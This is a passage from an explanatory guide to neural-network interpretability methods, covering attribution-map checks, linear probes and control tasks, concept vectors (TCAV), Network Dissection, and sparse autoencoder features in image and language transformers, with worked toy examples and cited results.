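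Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that methods that directly search for the regions whose removal matters most now lead these tests. In one comparison on images that a network had misclassified, *PhaseWin* (2026) reports more than twice the insertion score of RISE, an older method that averages the effects of random masks. These methods lead partly because they search for what the tests measure, which is an advantage for someone who wants to know what happens when a region disappears.

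*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a specified set of changes, and the network must have been trained on such changes. Gradients fail this definition because they describe only tiny changes, and masking fails it on any network that wasn't trained on masked inputs. This suggests training networks on masked inputs from the start, which doesn't help with existing networks.

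### Three checks for an attribution map

A user can test a map on their own network with a few extra runs:

1. **Change the baseline.** Compute integrated gradients from a black image, a white one and a blurred copy of the photograph. A region that appears with only one of them may reflect the baseline more than the photograph. Grad-CAM has no baseline, but trying another layer is a similar check.
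2. **Remove the highlighted region.** Cover it and run the network again. As when testing a reading of a unit, also cover equal areas elsewhere and try several kinds of filling. In the toy layer, covering the snout should reduce the "dog" score from 6 to 0, while covering a patch of lawn should leave it at 6. For a hidden unit, set its activation to zero and compare the fall in the score with the unit's attribution.
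3. **Randomise the weights.** Replace every weight with a random number and make the map again with the same settings. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) did this for 100 photographs and found that the regions selected before and after had an average overlap of only 4%. Compare signed scores as well as absolute ones, and run an edge detector on the same photographs to see how closely a map that ignores the network can match.

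The second check deserves the most weight because it tests a prediction about the network's output. If covering the highlighted region changes the score no more than covering other regions does, the map probably doesn't show what the network relied on. Alternatively, the image may contain the same evidence twice, as with a dog's two eyes, which can be tested by covering both regions together.

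## Use probes and concept vectors to test for a named property

Given enough labelled examples, a probe can measure how reliably a layer distinguishes photographs with grass from photographs without it. Attribution can show that part of a photograph affected the network's answer, and feature visualisations can suggest what the network detected there, but neither measures that reliability.

### Train a classifier on frozen activations

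The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a property and label a set of inputs that have it and a set that don't.
2. Freeze the network so that its weights can't change, run every input through it and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations.
4. Measure its accuracy on held-out inputs, which played no part in its training.

For an activation vector *h*, the classifier computes

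*w*·*h* + *b*

and predicts that the property is present if the result is positive. Training adjusts only *b*, a constant, and *w*, which contains one weight per unit.

In 2016, Alain and Bengio trained probes to predict the same classes the network was trained to predict. A probe on the raw input of ResNet-50 misclassified 99% of ImageNet photographs. The error fell almost steadily from block to block, reaching 31% at the last one. This regularity surprised them, because training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes easy to separate.

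Convolutional layers often have too many activations to train a probe on them directly. The first layers of Inception v3 have a few million, so a single probe would need gigabytes of memory and could easily memorise its training examples. For ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over all positions, which leaves one number per channel but discards the layout of the image.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

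Suppose unit 2 of the toy layer outputs at least 4 for every photograph with a green background and at most 1 for every other photograph. A probe with *w* = (0, 1, 0) and *b* = −2.5 will be right every time, even though the network doesn't use unit 2. For the dog on the lawn, with activation vector (3, 5, 0), the probe computes 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 and correctly predicts a green background.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested trained language models for properties such as the tense of a sentence. Probes did about as well when the model's task didn't require the property as when it did. Researchers call a property decodable if a classifier can extract it from a layer, whether or not the network uses it.

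A probe can detect a property that the network hasn't learned. In Alain and Bengio's small digit classifier, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the first few layers before training, when the weights were still random. A probe on an untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful baseline.

Low accuracy is also hard to interpret. Suppose a property is present when exactly one of two units is active. No straight line separates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four correctly. A later layer could still compute the property easily. *Excess Separability* (2026) treats a negative result as weak evidence of absence because the result covers only linear classifiers at one point in the network.

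### Control tasks and selectivity

A more powerful probe can find properties that a linear one misses, but it can also learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this for probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gives every distinct word a random tag, so "dog" might always get tag 12. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

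They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, with its weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

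All four are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network with 1,000 hidden units memorises random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the probe improved selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout is the usual way to limit a probe and randomly switches off some of its inputs during training, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

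Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes predicted part of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because it makes the word itself easier to identify, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

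*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the two tasks are too different to compare. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the best possible control probe just memorises each word's tag. This is a good reason not to treat selectivity as a measure of how much grammar a layer contains, but selectivity is still useful for detecting when a probe is powerful enough to memorise.

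Comparing a probe's results with those on random labels also won't reveal that it relies on the wrong property. A "dog" probe that relies on the grass in the photographs can do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, which gives it high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that a layer encodes the target property.

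Researchers can design a control for a cue they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would let a language model solve a task. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes on the layers in the main analysis scored higher than this control, so they must have detected something besides position. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

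### Match the examples

A probe's result can be uninterpretable if some cue always accompanies the label. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one meant to require deductive reasoning, one inductive and one abductive. A linear probe on the language model Qwen3-14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The researchers then subtracted from the activations everything they could predict linearly from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

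They conclude that the separation came entirely from format, but the test can't show this. Each kind of reasoning came from one benchmark, so subtracting the benchmark also subtracts the kind of reasoning. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three kinds separately. The study does show that its questions can't settle whether the model does so, and the same limit applies to any study that takes each category from a different source. A better test would use several benchmarks for each kind, with one kept out of training.

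Researchers can change one thing in an image and keep the rest. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way a bicycle was facing. They used these images to probe six small models that answer questions about images. For most concepts, they trained the probes on eight virtual towns and tested them on a town left out of training.

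Probes detected the presence of a pedestrian or traffic barrel almost perfectly from the later layers of each model's vision component onwards, but a bicycle's orientation was much harder to detect. The researchers had averaged the activations over all positions, so a probe could succeed only if individual positions encoded which way the bicycle faced. They then averaged the left and right sides of the image separately. This recovered orientation in some cases, especially at short distances, which shows how much a negative result can depend on how the activations are pooled.

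Sometimes a probe could detect the concept but the model still answered the question wrongly. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure, as opposed to a perceptual failure, in which the concept isn't linearly decodable at all. The two failures probably need different repairs. Accuracy also fell quickly as objects got further away, even though the researchers trained separate probes for each distance.

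### Remove or change the property

Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes. If *v* is the property's direction, scaled to length 1, subtracting (*h*·*v*)*v* from *h* removes that direction. For the dog on the lawn, removing the grass direction (0, 1, 0) changes (3, 5, 0) to (3, 0, 0), and the "dog" score remains 6. Removing the snout direction (1, 0, 0) instead leaves (0, 5, 0), and the score falls to 0.

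In a real layer, other directions may carry the same information. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained a probe, removed its directions, and repeated this on what remained until a new probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

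| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Removing information about where phrases start made no real difference to the predictions, although a probe could detect that information well. Part of speech clearly mattered, because removing it did far more damage than the control. Removing grammatical relations had an even larger effect, but this is weaker evidence because the procedure removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing almost any set of that many dimensions would ruin the predictions.

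Elazar and colleagues found essentially no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance. They tested only six properties, which is too few to establish a general rule, but the phrase example alone shows that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee importance. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so the phrase result applies only to the last layer.

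A removal can fail by leaving some of the property behind or by damaging other information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls success on the first count completeness and on the second selectivity, which is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure. It combines them as

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An intervention that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 but a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. One with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 has a reliability of only 0.45.

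Another approach, activation patching, replaces activations with those from a different input. Huang and Chang (2025) did this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, using a vision transformer they had trained to count black shapes. They took one shape's activations from a run on an image with two shapes and inserted them at the same place in a run on an image containing only that shape. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though probes could barely read the count from those activations. In the final layers, probes read the count with more than 90% accuracy, but patching had no effect.

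The second half of this result is not very surprising, because a standard vision transformer takes its answer from a separate summary vector, and by the end of the network the shapes' own activations can have little or no further influence on it. The first half is more interesting because it shows that a weak probe result can accompany a strong effect. However, each probe was applied to one position at a time, so the probes may have missed a count that was spread over several.

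A probe's direction can also mix features that the model uses with others that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split the direction of a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. Some of the features that aligned best with the probe were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for features that aligned only with the probe and 1% for random features.

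The 27% is the best case, from 54 features. When the researchers chose features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the figure was still higher for shared features (12.2%) than for probe-only ones (8.5%), but the gap was much smaller. Removing the shared features mostly changed "True" to "False" and did not make the model more accurate, so they are not a switch for honesty.

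### Concept vectors and the TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, combined probes with gradients. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), starts with images of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. It trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets by their activations in one layer. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give the concept vector *v*, which points from the random images towards the striped ones.

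For each photograph *x* of a class such as "zebra", TCAV then computes how fast the class score would change if the layer's activations moved a little in that direction:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*g*(*h*(*x*))·*v*

where *h*(*x*) is the layer's activations for the photograph and *g* is the part of the network that turns them into the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

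Suppose the values for ten photographs of zebras are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. Eight of the ten are positive, so the TCAV score for stripes is 0.8.

Whether 0.8 is high depends on the scores of meaningless concepts. A vector that separates one set of random images from another should score 0.5 on average, but a single one may score much higher or lower because photographs of zebras tend to have similar gradients. A random direction that raises the network's zebra output for one photograph will often raise it for most of the others. If 30 out of 100 random concepts score at least 0.8, the result for stripes is unremarkable, but if only two do, it is fairly good evidence that stripes matter.

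Kim and colleagues test a concept vector by retraining it many times, typically 500, with new random images each time, and checking whether the average score differs from 0.5. At InceptionV1's layer mixed4a, this test rejected a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class. But the concept images stay the same in every run, so the test can't detect a problem with them.

In the toy layer, such a problem can give grass the same TCAV score as snouts. Raising unit 1 by 1 raises the "dog" score by 2, and raising unit 2 has no effect. A snout vector of (1, 0, 0) therefore gives *S* = 2 for every photograph and a TCAV score of 1, while a grass vector of (0, 1, 0) gives 0 for both. If the images of grass include more dogs than the random images do, the grass vector might become (0.1, 0.995, 0). Then *S* = 0.2, a tenth of the value for snouts, but it is positive for every photograph, so the TCAV score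 for grass is also 1. The score will probably stay at 1 however often the researcher changes the random images.

This is possible because the score does not account for the size of *S*. Kim and colleagues note that a measure could include it. Reporting the average of *S* beside the TCAV score is an easy precaution.

Ignoring size also makes the score unstable. The same concept can score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, according to Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that using ten times as many random images reduces the variance of the concept vector about tenfold. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stops falling, because some photographs have an *S* so close to zero that even a tiny error in the vector can change the sign of *S*. It is therefore better to divide the random images among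 several runs and average the scores. If the vector itself is needed, perhaps to remove a concept, a single run with all the images is better.

More runs don't fix every problem with concept vectors. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier findings that vectors for the same concept differ between layers and between sets of example images, overlap with vectors for related concepts, and depend on where the concept appears in the image.

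Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each image, and varied how often the caption was correct. They used each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to estimate how much it relied on the picture. For cabs and cucumbers, the two classes they report, TCAV scores closely tracked this accuracy. When 50 people looked at saliency maps for two of these networks, they correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

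This is limited evidence in TCAV's favour, because the experiment supplied the only two concepts that could matter. A user looking for a spurious cue that nobody has thought of would not know which concepts to test.

### Network Dissection: labels for single units

Network Dissection, the method behind the counts of interpretable units mentioned earlier, starts with a unit rather than a concept and searches a list of concepts for the best match. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled a dataset for it called Broden, with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, people had marked the exact pixels that show them.

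The method finds the activation level that a unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of each image and keeps the area above that level. It then compares this area, *M*, with the area marked for a concept, *L*, over all the relevant images:

IoU = |*M* ∩ *L*| / |*M* ∪ *L*|

IoU stands for intersection over union. If the unit's area is 100 pixels, the concept's is 300 and they share 60, the union is 100 + 300 − 60 = 340 and the IoU is about 0.18. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best IoU was above 0.04.

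That threshold lets two areas of 1,000 pixels pass if they share only 77, but a low threshold makes sense because *M* is small by design. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels and *M* covers 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.05, even if all of *M* lies inside the concept. The researchers also report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

Their main result came from AlexNet, an older classifier. Replacing the channels in its last convolutional layer with the random mixtures described earlier reduced the number of distinct concepts that had a detector by 80%.

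The labels were sometimes wrong. Bau and colleagues took only units that people could interpret and asked raters whether each label described the image patches that activated the unit most. The raters accepted 71% of the labels for the last convolutional layer and 37% for the first, compared with 91% and 82% for labels written by other people. Broden has few concepts for simple shapes, and a unit that detects something not in Broden can't get the right label. The method also kept only the best match for each unit, so unit 3 of the toy layer would be labelled either "cat" or "car".

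### When the data shift

Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so testing on them can't show whether a probe will work on data from other sources. Most recent research on this concerns language models. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct, then tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. The table shows their results for a simple probe on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three sets of questions with short answers. A score of 1 means the probe ranks answers perfectly by reliability, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

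| Training data | Probe on a middle layer | Probe on the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| A mixture of other datasets, some for the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The probability that Llama assigned to its own answer, which requires no training, scored 0.57 on the same questions. The middle-layer probe did slightly better than this on familiar data but worse after every shift. The choice of layer changed the score by 0.09 on familiar data but by as much as 0.49 on unfamiliar data, so a standard test on familiar data would have missed most of this effect.

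Part of the decline depends on how the researchers judged correctness. After training on several datasets for a different task, the middle-layer probe scored 0.48 instead of 0.35 when a language model did the judging. That was still clearly below its 0.68 on familiar data.

Probes trained separately on each dataset still worked, so the information was still present. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the relationship between this information and the activations changes from one dataset to another. This resembles the illusion in BERT, where a neuron seemed to have a different meaning in each dataset.

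Other studies report similar failures. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier truth probes that failed on sentences containing a negation, perhaps because they had learned something that was only correlated with truth in their training data. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that predict how well someone writes a language performed 37.9% worse on new collections of text, apparently because they relied on the language and topic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes struggled with long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

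Probes can keep working when the data changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained probes to detect when a language model had confused details given in its prompt. Without retraining, the probes remained better at detecting this than the model's own confidence on all six models tested, whether the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting information. Each test changed only one thing, which is probably easier for a probe to handle than a new task. Theodoridis and colleagues' probes also worked in an unfamiliar town, but the same simulator produced both the training and test images.

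### Let a grid suggest the property and a probe measure it

It makes sense to start with an activation grid, which can suggest a property to probe for, and then use a probe, since only the probe gives an error rate.

An early example began in 2015, when Google researchers synthesised a picture for the "dumbbell" class and got a dumbbell with an arm attached. The picture suggested that the network associated dumbbells with arms, and Kim and colleagues later found independent evidence for this using TCAV. They collected 30 pictures of arms and 30 for each of several other concepts, and arms had the highest TCAV score for the dumbbell class.

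The tench is a good candidate for the same treatment, because the evidence so far shows only that hand detectors are active when the network sees one. Suppose an activation grid at mixed4d shows fingers around the fish. A researcher could continue as follows:

1. **Label the property.** Collect 400 photographs from outside ImageNet, half with hands and half without, and include fish equally often in both halves. Otherwise the probe may learn to detect fish.
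2. **Measure it.** Train a linear probe on 200 photographs and test it on the other 200. If it gets 188 right, its accuracy is 94%, with a margin of error of about three points. Repeat this with random labels and with an untrained copy of the network.
3. **Check the direction.** Rank new photographs by how strongly they activate the probe's direction, and synthesise a picture for it. When Kim and colleagues ranked images of stripes with a "CEO" concept vector, the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the vector had partly captured suits.
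4. **Remove it.** Subtract the hand direction at every position and classify photographs of tench again. Do the same with random directions.
5. **Change the data.** Repeat the test on photographs from another source, including tench that nobody is holding.

If removing the hand direction reduces accuracy on tench from 80% to 50%, while removing random directions leaves it at 79%, the network was probably relying on hands. But if accuracy falls just as far on lionfish, which people rarely hold, the removal has probably damaged something the network needs for fish in general.

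## Apply the three methods to transformers and sparse autoencoder features

Most of the examples so far come from convolutional networks, where an activation depends mainly on the part of the image around its position. This dependence is much weaker in a transformer, the design used in today's language models and many image models.

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and small square patches in an image. It keeps one activation vector for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, in proportions that the network computes for each input. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with its own neurons, then processes each token separately. Both parts add their results to the token's vector, which is called the residual stream.

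Suppose an image has two patches, a dog and a lawn. The dog patch's vector contains 5 units of a "dog" feature and the lawn patch's contains none. In one attention step, the dog patch takes 10% from itself and 90% from the lawn, which gives it 0.5 units. The lawn patch takes 80% from the dog and 20% from itself, which gives it 4. A detector applied to these results fires eight times as strongly on the lawn patch as on the dog patch, so cropping the patch with the highest activation gives a picture of grass, even though the feature came entirely from the dog.

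Many image transformers also have a class token, an extra vector that doesn't correspond to any patch and collects information from the whole image. Its features have no position in the image, so there is no particular region to crop.

### What a feature display contains

Researchers who study transformers often display sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. For images, the display is still a grid of top examples. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows the most strongly activating images, patches and class for each feature, and uses this display to label about 6,600 features in three networks. The patches helped most in early layers. For example, one first-layer feature detects L-shaped corners but stops responding if the edge of a patch cuts through the corner, which would have been hard to see from whole photographs.

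For text, the grid becomes rows of passages, with each token shaded by the feature's activation. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, and similar tools usually add a label written by a language model, a histogram of activations, and a list of the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. Each output token's score is the dot product of its direction with the feature's direction. If the feature's direction is (1, 2), a token with the direction (2, 1) scores 4, so the feature promotes it, and a token with the direction (1, −1) scores −1, so the feature suppresses it.

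The histogram shows how often a feature fires and how much of its behaviour the top passages leave out. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team warned in a 2025 post that an average over randomly chosen features can mislead because it doesn't penalise unclear features that fire constantly. Suppose 95 of 100 features are clear and each fires on 0.1% of tokens, while the other 5 are unclear and each fires on 20%. The 5 unclear features then produce about 91% of all activations.

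Feature labels also need checking. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a feature labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms. They measured how well it did this by AUC, the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random one without it. The feature scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after they translated the text into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Someone viewing only English passages would not see this failure. Another feature identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was about the names of researchers and scientific authors.

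### Trace a feature back to the patches that caused it

Attribution usually starts from the network's output, but it can start from any number inside the network, such as a feature's activation. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of an image transformer from the CLIP family, then scored how much each input patch contributed to a feature's activation. They call the resulting map the feature's effective receptive field.

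One feature, which the researchers named "Despair", fired most strongly on a patch of bare floor, so someone who looked only at the most active patches would have seen floors. The attribution map pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the researchers report that the feature fires only when the pills appear together with a frowning face.

They checked the maps with an insertion test, starting from a blank image and measuring how quickly the feature's activation returned. They restored patches either in the order given by attribution or in the order given by the activations themselves. Suppose a picture has four patches, showing pills, a face, the floor and a wall, and the feature reaches 8 on the full picture:

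| Patches restored | Attribution order (pills, face, floor, wall) | Activation order (floor, wall, pills, face) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Average as a share of 8 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

In the real test, restoring patches in order of attribution recovered the activation much faster than restoring them in order of activation, across the layers. Attribution helped a little even for features that fired in the expected place. The best attribution method was AttnLRP, which passes a value back through the network with special rules for attention. These results are decent evidence that the attribution maps find patches that are enough to activate a feature. But a mostly blank image is unlike the network's normal inputs, and the test doesn't show that only the restored patches would work.

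Han and colleagues say that the two kinds of map frequently differ. They inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and flagged those that fired in a different place from what caused them to fire. Before layer 9, such features were rare and all belonged to the class token. They were most common at layer 22, at about 14%. Because the sample was only 100 features, the true figure for that layer could plausibly be from 8% to 22%, and the researchers acknowledge that their judgements were subjective. For most features, then, the top patches are a reasonable place to look for the cause, but a reader can't tell from the patches alone which features are the exceptions.

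The same team extended the method in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026). Feature 14 of layer 22 fired at seemingly arbitrary places, but its attribution maps highlighted three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. The researchers named it "Three". This interpretation is appealing, but testing the feature on pictures of two and four objects would strengthen it. Another feature, on the class token, had no top patch to show, but its maps gave viewers something to look at and consistently highlighted green areas.

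The 2026 paper repeats the insertion test with a similar result, but describes the evidence more cautiously. It calls the test a proxy and changes the method's name from "Causal Feature Explanation" to "Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation".

*SALVE* uses a related method called Grad-FAM, which adapts Grad-CAM to explain a feature instead of a class. On a photograph of a church and a golf ball that the network classified as "church", Grad-CAM highlighted the tower. Grad-FAM also found a feature responding to the ball, so the network had detected the ball even though it didn't output that label. Strengthening the golf-ball feature changed the classification to "golf ball".

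### Map the dictionary instead of the activations

A dictionary with tens of thousands of features is too large to read one display at a time, so researchers also draw maps of features. These maps look much like activation atlases, but each point stands for one direction in the dictionary instead of an average of activation vectors. A crowded area in a feature map therefore shows that the dictionary has many similar features, which may seldom fire, whereas one in an atlas shows kinds of activation that are common in the data.

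For the layer with 20 directions for objects and 20 for backgrounds, an ideal feature map needs only 40 points, one for each direction, rather than one for each of the hundreds of combinations. It includes "dog" and "underwater" even if no photograph in the sample contains both. But it doesn't show which features occur together, which is the main purpose of an atlas.

Flattening distorts both. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found two features for music albums that were nearest neighbours in the original space but not on a UMAP map. Their tool therefore adds a network diagram built with ball mapper, which covers the features with overlapping balls of a chosen radius and connects balls that share a feature, much as *TopoAct* connects clusters. One ball contained features for sugar, honey and bees,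 linking food with animals.

The tool takes a list of concepts from the user and shows only the features with similar written labels, out of about 65,000 in each layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. This makes the map readable but also dependent on the labels, as the researchers acknowledge. Searching for "fox" mostly found features about Fox News. A feature like the one for Italian places, whose label is about scientific authors, would probably not appear in a search for Italy.

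### Are the features better to look at than neurons?

People generally find sparse autoencoder features clearer than neurons. For each layer of an image transformer, the study that labelled 6,600 features also drew 640 displays at random from features and neurons. Raters judged whether each display was interpretable without knowing which kind it showed, scoring 1 for yes, 0.5 for maybe and 0 for no. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated features higher in every layer. Scores were lowest in the middle layers, partly because the features there included things like vanishing points and the gap between two objects. Features also had clearer pictures than neurons in the DINOv3 pilot.

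Both studies measured how clear a display looks, and clear displays are easy to get. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. Besides the close scores on automated interpretability already mentioned, the random versions scored 0.69 at predicting labelled properties from a few features, compared with 0.72 for the trained ones, and 0.73 at editing what the model does, compared with 0.72. Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that the features are real, though these results don't show that trained features are meaningless.

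Neurons may also have had an unfair trial. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that lets the language model Llama 3.1 8B choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They kept the circuit's activations, set all others to their averages, and calculated

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

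where *m* is the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one. If *m* is 4 for the whole model, 0 when every unit is at its average and 3.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95.

About 200 neurons inside the MLPs were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, matching the autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used the MLPs' outputs, which needed circuits about 100 times as large. The researchers plausibly suggest that the difference arises because an MLP applies a nonlinear function to each inner neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons. The network doesn't do this to the individual numbers in the MLP's output or in the residual stream, so any one of them would be less likely to mean something.

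That may explain why neurons did badly in the image study, which took its features, and probably its neurons, from the residual stream. The attribution method also mattered. Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than features did with integrated gradients, and the difference disappeared only with a newer method called RelP. But a small circuit isn't necessarily easy to understand, and the task, choosing between "is" and "are", was simple.

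*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, October 2026) identified a further problem for images. A standard autoencoder handles each patch separately, and shuffling the patches of a photograph doesn't change its training objective. The objective therefore doesn't encourage it to use the same feature for neighbouring patches of the same lawn. In practice, several features often share one concept, and each feature's map has holes.

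Suppose a row of four grass patches can use either of two similar features, A and B. The standard objective is indifferent between A, A, A, A and A, B, A, B if both reconstruct the activations equally well. The researchers add a penalty for differences between neighbours,

Σ *wᵢⱼ* |*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*|²

where *sᵢ* lists the amounts of the features at patch *i* and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of the connection between two patches. With A as (1, 0), B as (0, 1) and weights of 1, the first row costs 0. The second costs 2 for each of its three neighbouring pairs, or 6. A separate part of each patch's description, which the penalty leaves free to change between neighbours, covers edges and small objects.

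They tested this on DINOv2, an image transformer, using photographs in which people had marked every object. For each class of object, they found the single feature that detected it best and divided its F1 score, which accounts for both missed patches and false alarms, by the score of a linear probe. For one standard type of autoencoder, the best features reached 57.5% of the probe's score without the penalty and 65.4% with it. A measure of how well the features followed the outlines of regions also rose, from 15.5 to 25.9.

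Some of this improvement is almost guaranteed, since the penalty favours smooth maps and the measures give them higher scores. If the network's representation of grass is patchy, a smooth feature describes it less faithfully. To address this, the researchers tested the new method on artificial data with known concepts. It recovered the concepts better in 96% of comparisons, but they designed those data to vary smoothly too. The method also reconstructs activations less well, mostly in their fine detail. The researchers accept this because most marked objects cover large areas, but a network may still use the detail.

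### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

A probe learns from labels, so it has an advantage over any single feature on data like its training data. Researchers hoped that a classifier restricted to a few meaningful sparse autoencoder features would do better when examples are scarce or the data change. Two studies in 2025 tested this on language models.

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on up to 128 features of Gemma 2 9B, choosing those whose average activations differed most between the two answers. They compared this classifier with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations.

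The main test imitated someone who tries every method and keeps the one that does best on a validation set. With plenty of data, this person would choose the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks. Average performance on new examples then fell slightly, because some of those choices did well in validation by luck. Autoencoders didn't help with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either. They often did worse than an ordinary probe on eight tasks with altered data, including the one about living rooms.

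The study is probably most useful for showing how easily a weak comparison could have reversed this conclusion. Using only the last token of each text, the autoencoder beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks. This rose to 19.6% when it could use every token, but fell to 8.7% when the researchers also gave the ordinary probe a good way to use every token.

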